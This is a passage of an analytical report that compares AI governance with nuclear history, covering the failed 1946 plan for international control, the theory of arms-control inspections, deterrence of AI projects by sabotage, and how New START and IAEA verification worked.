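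Hatz finds the work on domestic regulation quite optimistic. That makes sense, because companies run many nuclear power stations and a national regulator can inspect them without a rival government's consent. Private ownership and distrust between states are therefore much smaller problems here than in the comparison with weapons.

Her central finding is that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even if the two are not closely similar, because the comparison supplies concepts, gives warnings and widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss.

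Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* applies two games from cold-war strategy to the AI race. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. Which game describes the AI race depends on whether a government would rather lose the race or have neither side stop. If losing is worse, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and promises to slow down need enforcement. If an unstopped race is worse, perhaps because it could end in extinction, the race is Chicken, and a government should slow down even if its rival won't. This distinction is useful for AI policy, but it doesn't depend on the nuclear case, which only made the games famous.

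Warnings drawn from nuclear history depend on similarity more than Hatz allows. She argues that their insight comes from the differences between the two cases. That is true of the doubts about an IAEA for AI, since software is harder to track than uranium and the same inspections may therefore fail. But Ord's warning assumes that AI companies would leak much as the Manhattan Project did. The usual lesson of the 1946 plan, that rivals reject an arrangement that locks in one country's lead, assumes that governments would react to AI as the Soviet Union reacted to the bomb. If AI and nuclear technology are too different, these two warnings fail, as do the proposals to copy nuclear governance.

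The historical precedents for bold policies are similarly limited. They show that serious people once considered international control of a dangerous technology, which can make it easier to discuss such control for AI, but they don't show that it would work. Governments never adopted the 1946 plan. Horowitz and Kahn argue that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical measures, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, contends that nuclear analogies are already misdirecting AI policy.

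Hatz accepts that transferring a nuclear policy directly would require much closer similarity, so her defence does not cover Altman's or Hassabis's use of the IAEA as a model. A warning can rule out one institution without showing that another would succeed. Supporters of copying an institution would have to identify what made it work and show that AI has the same feature. Supporters of chip controls at least attempt this when they argue that advanced AI depends on scarce equipment, as bombs depend on scarce material.

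## Why did the plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy fail?

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs and put the plants that made them under an international authority, provided that every other country accepted the same control. By the end of the year the negotiations had failed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and examines what it could teach people who hope for similar agreements on AI. The effort began with physicists who tried to control the bomb before anyone had built one.

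### Szilard's pact of silence

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron hits an atomic nucleus and releases two more neutrons, each of those can hit another nucleus, and the number of neutrons doubles at every step. Szilard saw that this might be used to make a bomb. He patented the idea in 1934 and offered the patent to the British War Office, which had agreed by 1936 to keep it secret, according to the research project AI Impacts. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists correctly thought his mechanism unworkable, and suspected that he wanted the patent for money.

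The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made the danger much less remote. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi to keep fission research quiet, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down something that would probably never happen, whereas Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would.

By March 1939 teams in New York and Paris had each found that fission releases neutrons, and the Paris team had published this. No one had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Szilard and his friends designed a scheme to keep that number unpublished without denying anyone credit. Physicists would send papers to journals, which would record who was first but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts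 privately. Prominent British physicists promised their support, a rival laboratory in Washington agreed, and so did the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and expected the manuscripts to leak. He had little reason to believe that everyone would keep the pact, since he had heard of it only from two refugees who were peripheral figures in American physics. If someone else published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. In April the French published their measurement. A week later, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), German officials held a secret meeting on fission and a project began in the war office.

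Katja Grace investigated Szilard's record in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. She wanted to check whether he had, as people had claimed, foreseen a dangerous technology and successfully reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusion that Joliot's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. But Ord's account makes it doubtful that silence could have held them back for long, because Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week of physicists learning about fission.

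Secrecy was more likely to work for later and less obvious findings. Physicists were censoring themselves fairly thoroughly by the middle of 1940, and Weart lists the routes to both bombs later dropped on Japan among the discoveries that went unpublished that spring. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

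### Bohr's appeals

Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on controlling it. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he warned of an arms race and called for a full exchange of information and a guarantee of common security. He did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement or what would happen to existing weapons and factories.

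Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr believed his meeting with Roosevelt had gone well, but Roosevelt came away seeing him mainly as a possible security risk. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so telling Stalin about it would have given away less than Churchill feared.

The idea of international control gained ground in Washington once the world knew about the bomb. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime science for the US government, proposed that countries first share basic research and then admit inspectors. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

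### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Oppenheimer drafted most of the report, which the committee finished in March.

The committee assumed that inspection alone would not work. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also contribute to a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what its owner intended. The committee therefore proposed taking the plants out of national control. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own all uranium mines, run all refining and production of fissile material, and do all research with military uses. Countries could still build power stations, which the authority would fuel and inspect.

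The plan would have made cheating much easier to recognise. No government would have had a legitimate reason to run its own uranium mine or enrichment plant, so discovering one would have proved a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also have spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would start far ahead of the others if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

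The report had two serious weaknesses. First, it relied on "denaturing", mixing reactor fuel with another isotope (a variant of the same element) to make it hard to use in a bomb. The drafters admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse the process, and other scientists criticised the idea as soon as the report was published. Denaturing never worked as hoped. Second, the report left open whether the authority would destroy the American bombs or keep them, probably on purpose, because supporters of international control disagreed about it.

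### What Baruch changed, and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and rewrote important parts of it. On 14 June he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Joshua Williams, Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan of his own.

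| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | The authority owns and runs them, including mining | The authority runs the most dangerous; private companies mine and refine | No international ownership; states promise not to make or use bombs |
| Violations | Openness and cooperation, with no immediate punishment | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly atomic attack | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws |
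| Veto in the UN Security Council | Not a central issue | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |
| First major step | Sharing of information, in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | Destruction of all bombs within three months |
| American bombs | Given up last | Given up last | Destroyed at the start |

Baruch insisted most on ending the veto, which would have let any of the Security Council's five permanent members block punishment for violations. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this a distraction, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could still respond, even by going to war, and a veto could not stop them. But Baruch had told the American public that ending the veto was essential, which left him little room to drop the demand.

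In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention amounted to a rejection. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 it and the United States had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them.

### Which explanations hold up

The order of steps in Baruch's plan gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said that Moscow had only "two cards" to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan required Moscow to give up both at the start, while the United States went on making bombs. If the United States then abandoned the plan, it would keep what it had learned. The Soviet proposal was just as one-sided, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had shown that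 inspection worked, while large Soviet armies remained in Europe.

Smaller steps might have narrowed the gap but could not have closed it. Once the Soviet Union had revealed where its laboratories were, it could not have taken that information back, whereas the United States could have rebuilt its bombs for as long as it had the plants and engineers. Soviet fears of a preventive attack were also reasonable. Several American generals favoured one while only the United States had the bomb, and US planners struggled to choose targets because they didn't know where the Soviet facilities were. Inspectors would have found out, so any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like preparation for an attack.

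Distrust made agreement even harder. In early 1946 Americans learned of a Soviet spy ring, and Soviet troops missed a deadline to leave Iran. By mid-year Truman's government had given up on agreement and, like Stalin's, was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

A common explanation, which the campaign group ControlAI also gives in *Cold War to Code War*, is that the plan failed because of national sovereignty. Stalin certainly opposed foreign inspectors, but the Soviet objection was partly to who would be in charge. A Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation expected any international authority to be "in reality, probably… American", and the United States and its allies did dominate the United Nations. The talks never got far enough to show whether Congress would have surrendered American plants to foreigners.

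Secrecy distorted American judgement. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. Bush and his colleague James Conant had said in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union took almost five. Wartime secrecy rules stifled their disagreement with Groves, and his access to secrets made his forecast hard to challenge. One war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year. Officials who believed in a long monopoly saw little need to bargain it away. Better information would not necessarily have produced a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe think more alarm about Soviet progress might instead have made a preventive strike more likely.

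Domestic politics partly explains the hard terms. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted it. Scientists who might have improved the plan were busy fighting over whether the military or civilians should run the American programme. In a September 1945 survey, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the bomb's secret, although 90 percent thought other countries would soon have the bomb.

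The strongest explanation is that Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and would have rejected almost any plan. Gromyko said so 40 years later, but added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Stalin's refusal may therefore have depended partly on what he expected Truman to do. The Soviet evidence is thinner than the American, but nobody has produced good evidence that Stalin would have accepted the original Acheson-Lilienthal terms.

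Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think a better-run process would probably not have saved international control. That would have taken a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of roughly equal strength. Baruch's changes made a bad situation worse but probably did not decide the outcome.

### Lessons for AI from a single case

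The usual objection to drawing lessons from the 1946 negotiations is that they happened only once. We can't test whether a different negotiator would have succeeded, and if the failure had several sufficient causes, we can learn little about any one of them from the outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe accept this and recommend studying how people behaved during the episode more than how it ended. Ord similarly compares the history of the atomic bomb to an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", which can warn of dangers but can't serve as a map.

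The claim that a shock can make bold proposals possible holds up fairly well here. Bohr made no progress in 1944, but within a year of Hiroshima a far more detailed version of his idea was official American policy. The bomb was not the only cause, since the end of a terrible war and the founding of the United Nations also made people more open to new institutions. But no other weapon attracted such radical proposals in the 1940s, which suggests that the bomb itself mattered a great deal. The opening lasted less than a year, and some officials were never sincere about negotiations, backing them because they were popular and expecting to blame Moscow when the talks failed. For AI, the case suggests that people who want an ambitious agreement should work out the details before a crisis, but it can't show that a crisis would make rivals accept the agreement.

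More than one case supports the lesson that secrets leak. Szilard's pact failed because one laboratory refused. The Manhattan Project failed to keep out spies despite guards and censorship, and Ord bases his warning to AI developers on that failure. Ord also calls the bomb "something of a natural experiment" because five major powers attempted it. Comparing their attempts helps answer questions about how to build a bomb, but the programmes were not independent. For example, British scientists had to tell the Americans that a uranium bomb needed fast neutrons. The comparison doesn't help much with questions about control because there was only one serious negotiation.

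Secrecy can be useful even when some information leaks, as the unpublished findings of 1940 show. The effects of disclosure are also hard to judge. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an account of how it had made the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe say that the report helped the Soviet programme, and that the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (2025) maintains that the government designed the report to make the bomb harder to copy, and succeeded. Both accounts could be partly true if the report helped with some problems and hid the importance of others.

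The case gives good support to the claim that secrecy damages deliberation, because Groves was badly wrong and the people silenced by the secrecy rules were much closer to the truth. But the claim doesn't always hold, and Zaidi and Dafoe themselves note that secret talks, such as Richard Nixon's approach to China, can allow concessions that a hostile public would punish. An AI company or government could keep model weights secret and still let informed critics challenge its forecasts.

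Grace's study is more relevant to what one person can do than to treaties. Szilard predicted the bomb correctly, and he and Albert Einstein alerted Roosevelt in 1939. But the committee Roosevelt set up in response does not seem to have caused the American programme to speed up later. Ord says the committee was badly run and short of money, and that its head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. An accurate early warning was therefore not enough, although we can't tell from one physicist's career how often such warnings succeed.

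The order of steps in the plan best illustrates the third lesson, that a leader's plan looks to its rival like an attempt to stay ahead. Soviet complaints alone would be weak evidence of an imbalance, because Moscow also wanted propaganda victories. Wallace's criticism is more convincing, since he sat in Truman's cabinet and saw the same imbalance. Given Stalin's intentions, a fairer plan might still have failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the NPT became possible later because both superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other.

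A country that leads in AI and proposes international control would face the same difficulty if it asked rivals to open their data centres first and promised to limit its own best models only afterwards. In 1946 neither side offered an early concession that would have left it worse off even if the talks failed. The leading country in AI could offer one to test its rivals' sincerity at less risk.

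## When do rival states agree to limit a weapon, and does AI meet the conditions?

Rival states could save money and lower the risk of war by limiting their weapons together, yet they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that each side's fear of the other cheating only partly explains this, because a government could let foreign inspectors go anywhere at any time and would then be unable to cheat unnoticed. In their view, governments refuse such inspections because the inspectors would also learn things that could help an attacker.

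### Enough access, but not too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another wants to prevent this. Inspections must catch cheating often enough to deter it, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by breaking the deal and using what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. An agreement with inspections is therefore possible only if some level of access is both enough to deter cheating and safe to give. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

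If one ignores the discounting of future gains, their condition for deterring cheating is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is what the cheat would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

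Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 10 percent, G is 100, k is 2 and S is 20. The expected gain from cheating is 8 (0.1 × 100 − 2). The expected loss is (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 20, which reaches 8 when τ is one third. To deter cheating, inspectors therefore need at least a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat in each period.

The upper limit depends on how much inspections reveal, and a simpler rule for this than Coe and Vaynman's is enough. Suppose the inspecting state would lose 30 by breaking the deal, and what its inspectors have learned is worth 50 × τ, where τ is the detection rate. It will keep the deal as long as τ is no more than 60 percent. Both states would then accept inspections with a detection rate between 33 and 60 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

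| Assumption | Least detection that deters cheating | Most that is safe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 33% | 60% | Deal with inspections |
| Inspections reveal twice as much | 33% | 30% | No deal |
| A secret effort is twice as likely to succeed | 87.5% | 60% | No deal |
| Satellites and spies alone detect 40% | 33% | Not relevant | Deal without inspections |

In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon, because they could raise the detection rate until cheating was no longer worthwhile. On this theory, a dangerous weapon is hard to limit mainly when inspections expose other secrets.

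The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 fit the theory well. They could limit battleships without inspections because spies and newspapers could hardly miss a huge ship that took years to build. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, since conscripts and civil aircraft factories could switch quickly to war. Inspections might have solved that problem, but Britain refused them. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and its naval minister feared that inspections would expose "the bareness of the cupboard". That would have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

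This helps explain Iraq's behaviour before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that hid the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and American spies had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

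The documents show that leaders worried about this trade-off, but not how often it was decisive. Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of all global arming over two centuries, but those races also had other causes, and the Soviet evidence is thinner than the American. The theory also assumes that both governments would gain from a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the two sides must be open to a deal in principle before enforcement matters, and that they did not seem to be when it was written.

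### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the trade-off worse. Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so they look at how easily an outsider can tell the two apart and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the military and civilian versions look alike, and what they see reveals more about other things when the technology is widely used. They sorted 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

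| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits, with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: limits, checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: limits, with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites since 1970: almost no limits |

They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the treaty banning biological weapons, which has no effective way to check compliance. Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can end up in the dead zone. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban them, and both had reason to fear an arms race. But a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the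 American space shuttle, and the United States could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration thought they would expose too much about other military and commercial satellites.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and governments won't want to show that code to a rival because they use similar software throughout their armed forces and industries. Alan Hickey argues in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) that general-purpose models make it easy to convert a civilian system to military use, so each government finds it harder to judge the other's intentions.

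This prediction is by analogy, because AI is not among the 24 technologies in the study, which covers weapons and the platforms that carry them but leaves out technologies that merely improve them. Only five technologies fall in the dead zone, and the researchers who proposed the theory also did the sorting. The prediction is also about military uses of AI. A limit on training the most powerful models would be a different kind of agreement, because it would cover all training, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to tell a military model from a civilian one.

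Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the powers of the 1930s had a similar option. They could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made tanks easier to control but required an absurd sacrifice. For AI, the sacrifice depends on where the limit is set. A ban on superintelligence might take away little that anyone now uses, whereas a ban on training anything better than today's models would mean giving up many useful products. Such limits would still require a way to measure training from outside, and the fewer chips a dangerous model needs, the more places inspectors would have to look.

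Technologies can also leave the dead zone, or never enter it. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, but in 1972 they signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I), with no inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the missiles, which had moved from launch pads like those of space rockets into underground silos. Both changes probably helped, but they suggest different policies for AI. Governments should invest in ways to monitor computing if the satellites mattered most, or try to make military AI look different from civilian AI if the silos did.

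Vaynman and Volpe favour the latter course in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on the race to build AI that can do most valuable mental work at least as well as people. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would give military AI recognisable features, such as watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid losing access to markets. But a label identifies only the systems whose owners apply it. A government could cheat by running an unlabelled civilian model in a weapon, so the cartel would still need a way to check unlabelled systems.

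### Whether rivals want limits

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compare past attempts to restrict weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They divide the conditions for success into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with how horrible it seems. Feasibility depends on such things as whether the rule draws a clear line, whether states can check compliance and how many must take part. They conclude that governments are unlikely to ban military AI in general but might restrict particular uses.

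On these criteria, AI does poorly on military value and clarity but rather well on the number of states that would have to agree. American and Chinese companies control most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement between their two governments could for now cover most of the training that matters.

Matthijs Maas is somewhat more hopeful. In a 2019 article on whether arms control for military AI is viable, he argued from nuclear history that widely held norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can get governments to start working towards limits. He also warned that complex AI systems will have accidents even when governments promise to keep humans in control. Hatz cites him for the view that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons. Rivals could therefore agree to restrict one dangerous application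 while still competing in the rest.

Boudreaux and colleagues set a harder condition. They think the NPT had to wait until the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and they don't expect a comparable agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like and see a benefit in joint restraint.

Mutual vulnerability may partly explain the NPT, but the treaty is an awkward precedent because it mainly restricted countries without the bomb. The interwar naval powers agreed to limits even though they could not annihilate each other, so arms control does not always require mutual vulnerability. The closest AI equivalent of the NPT seems to be a deal in which the United States and China keep their own models and stop dangerous ones from spreading to others. Such a deal is easier to imagine than limits on the two countries' own models, but it would not end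 the race between them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state close to superintelligence might lose control of its AI or use it to dominate everyone else. Either outcome would threaten a rival government's survival, so they expect that government to try to disable the project first.

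A state could respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance by spying on the project and secretly spoiling its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers or their power and cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. A government that expected this would see little point in bidding for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and they believe something like it already exists because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities, making clear which attacks would follow which provocations, and leaving the projects somewhat exposed to sabotage.

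The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the cold-war standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAD, a government retaliates after an attack, so it needs only to know that it has been hit and to have enough weapons left. A government acting on MAIM instead attacks before its rival has done any harm, based on its judgement of what the rival is about to build.

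Preventive war against a country seeking its first bomb is a closer parallel, and the record is not reassuring. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the late 1940s, but in 2003 it invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

Critics responded quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists among them David Abecassis of MIRI, who called for changes to meet the conditions for deterrence, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who replied with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Much of the disagreement is about what a government could know about its rival's progress. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the model inside is about to become much more capable. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect spies and hackers to supply that information. That seems reasonable for companies with ordinary commercial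 security, but much less so for a secret government project, which is what MAIM most depends on detecting.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because no event in AI is as unmistakable as a nuclear test. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems improve AI with little human help, as especially dangerous. That concern is sensible, but companies may automate their research gradually, with no obvious point at which they cross the line. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that a precise red line lets a rival go right up to it. Leaders also dislike rigid commitments, and he notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out threats to enforce red lines in the past decade.

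A strike might start a war, so Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on milder forms of sabotage and think that bombing would probably be unnecessary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how long milder sabotage would be enough, because projects may become so well defended against hackers and saboteurs that only missiles could stop them. Leaving projects exposed to sabotage would avoid this, but Mueller doubts that American companies would easily accept it, or that a government could make such a large and scattered industry vulnerable enough. *Against racing to AGI* still considers deterrence promising if disaster is close, but expects attacks to delay advanced AI rather than end its development.

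If each side threatened to damage the other's AI in return for an attack on its own, the threat might not deter the side that was behind. Mueller and two colleagues compare that side to a chess player who gives up a rook to take a queen. Wider retaliation would hurt the attacker more, but the threat of it is less believable if the attack is small or secret, especially if nobody can prove who was responsible.

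The most basic objection is that the first country with AGI might be able to prevent its rival from hitting back, by locking it out of its own networks. Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026) argues that MAD kept the peace because neither superpower could do this. If AGI makes it possible, each side would rather release an unsafe system than come second. Hendrycks and his co-authors agree that the advantage would be enormous, which is why they expect rivals to attack before anyone can gain it. Both sides therefore assume that AI could give one country a decisive lead.

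James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disputes that assumption in the same collection as Mueller. He argues that even a country with far better AI could never test its plan for a disarming strike, and that its nuclear-armed rival could add decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country could lose the AI race and survive, so it would have less reason to sabotage the winner or to rush. But governments act on what they believe, as Mueller says, and exaggerated claims about AGI could frighten one into attacking. He advises the leading country not to oversell its AI.

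A policy of sabotage could also make a treaty harder to reach. Inspectors who learn how a data centre gets its power, or where its security is weak, are also collecting information that saboteurs could use. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this reduces how much access a state can safely give. The effect would be small if both sides already knew how to cripple each other's projects, and large if they had begun to protect their own projects against sabotage.

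### Would China keep an agreement?

China says it wants international rules for AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, presented a global action plan for governing AI at a conference in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan calls for countries to cooperate on developing and regulating AI, but this commits China to much less than a limit on its own models would.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, believe that China wants such rules in order to break them. They argue that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would protect Chinese companies that did not. They also think that China is behind in models and chips and would gain from anything that slowed the United States. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing,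 and to move as fast as possible. They disclose at the end that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section on the current state of AI.

Their evidence for Chinese intentions is indirect, consisting mainly of trade disputes and of German and Soviet behaviour under earlier treaties. Even if China wants an advantage, that would not rule out a deal. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that governments have negotiated for disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time, as the Nixon administration did in the ABM Treaty. If China is behind and wants the leader to slow down, it has a reason to offer something in return.

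In Coe and Vaynman's theory, a rival's honesty also matters less if inspectors can catch it cheating. Dodge and Hochberg say they can't, because inspectors can't check computing time, model weights or engineering talent. That is convincing for weights and talent, but less so for computing time, because their own policy depends on knowing where advanced chips go. They admit that present controls have serious gaps, and cite a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents that found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If governments could track chips well enough to deny them to China, they could use some of the same information to check an agreement. If they couldn't, both policies would be hard to enforce.

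Sceptics have a stronger case when they ask what would happen after inspectors caught a violation. According to another paper from Dodge's institute, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Washington usually avoids confronting cheats to protect the negotiations. Germany's rearmament after the First World War supports the worry. Coe and Vaynman report that British and French officials thought Allied inspections in Germany worked while they lasted. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the Allies knew of later violations and did little about them. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that the other side responds once it detects cheating. For AI, that response would have to come quickly, since a cheat could gain a great deal during a year of diplomatic protests.

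## How are nuclear agreements verified, and how well has it worked?

Verification usually begins with a declaration, in which a government reports what weapons it has and where. Others then look for evidence that the report is false. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that declarations are useful even when a government lies, because a detailed lie is easier to expose. If Russia declared only its total number of long-range missiles, an outsider would have to find a great many of them to prove the total wrong, but if it declared the number at each base, a visit to one base might be enough.

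### Counting missiles and warheads

The SALT I agreements of 1972 had no inspections, because the Soviet Union feared spying. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites, radars and other intelligence equipment, known as "national technical means". Both promised not to interfere with that equipment or deliberately hide weapons from it. A government that covered its missile silos would therefore break the agreement even if it had no extra missiles.

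The INF Treaty of 1987 added inspectors. Their work was fairly simple, since a single missile of a banned type would prove a violation. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk was harder to inspect, because it had made the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*.

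The inspectors monitored the fence around each factory without going inside. Anything large enough to contain a banned missile had to leave through a gate where they could measure it, weigh it or, if necessary, X-ray it. This eased the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe between detecting cheating and exposing secrets, because the Americans could check what came out of Votkinsk without seeing how the factory worked.

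By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Inspections ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence when it publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the charge. Baker counts the development of a banned missile among the violations that verification caught, but the treaty still ended in 2019.

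New START had no resident inspectors, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful. The earlier START I treaty had counted a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, but New START's inspectors counted the actual warheads. Up to ten of the 18 inspections a year could take place at bases with deployed weapons. The hosts declared how many warheads each missile there carried, the inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened its nose to show them the warheads, which were covered.

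One missile is a tiny sample, but the hosts did not know in advance which one the inspectors would pick. If a country secretly put extra warheads on a fifth of its missiles, a single random check would have a 20 percent chance of catching one of them, and ten checks about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

The US State Department counted 328 inspections under New START and more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of weapons. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume after the pandemic, saying that Western travel restrictions put its own inspectors at a disadvantage. The United States declared Russia in violation in January 2023. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, and the United States responded by withholding its own data.

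Russia announced this breach, so detecting it didn't require satellites, but the breach reduced what each side could later find out about the other. In early 2025 the State Department said that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024. A few years earlier, American inspectors could have visited a base to count warheads.

### Accounting for plutonium and uranium

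The IAEA has to track nuclear material in the form of powder, liquid and gas as well as solid fuel. Governments declare their nuclear facilities and require the operators to keep accounts of all the material there. Inspectors check these accounts by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. They also check the layout of each plant against its plans, so that they know where someone could use a hidden pipe or door to remove material.

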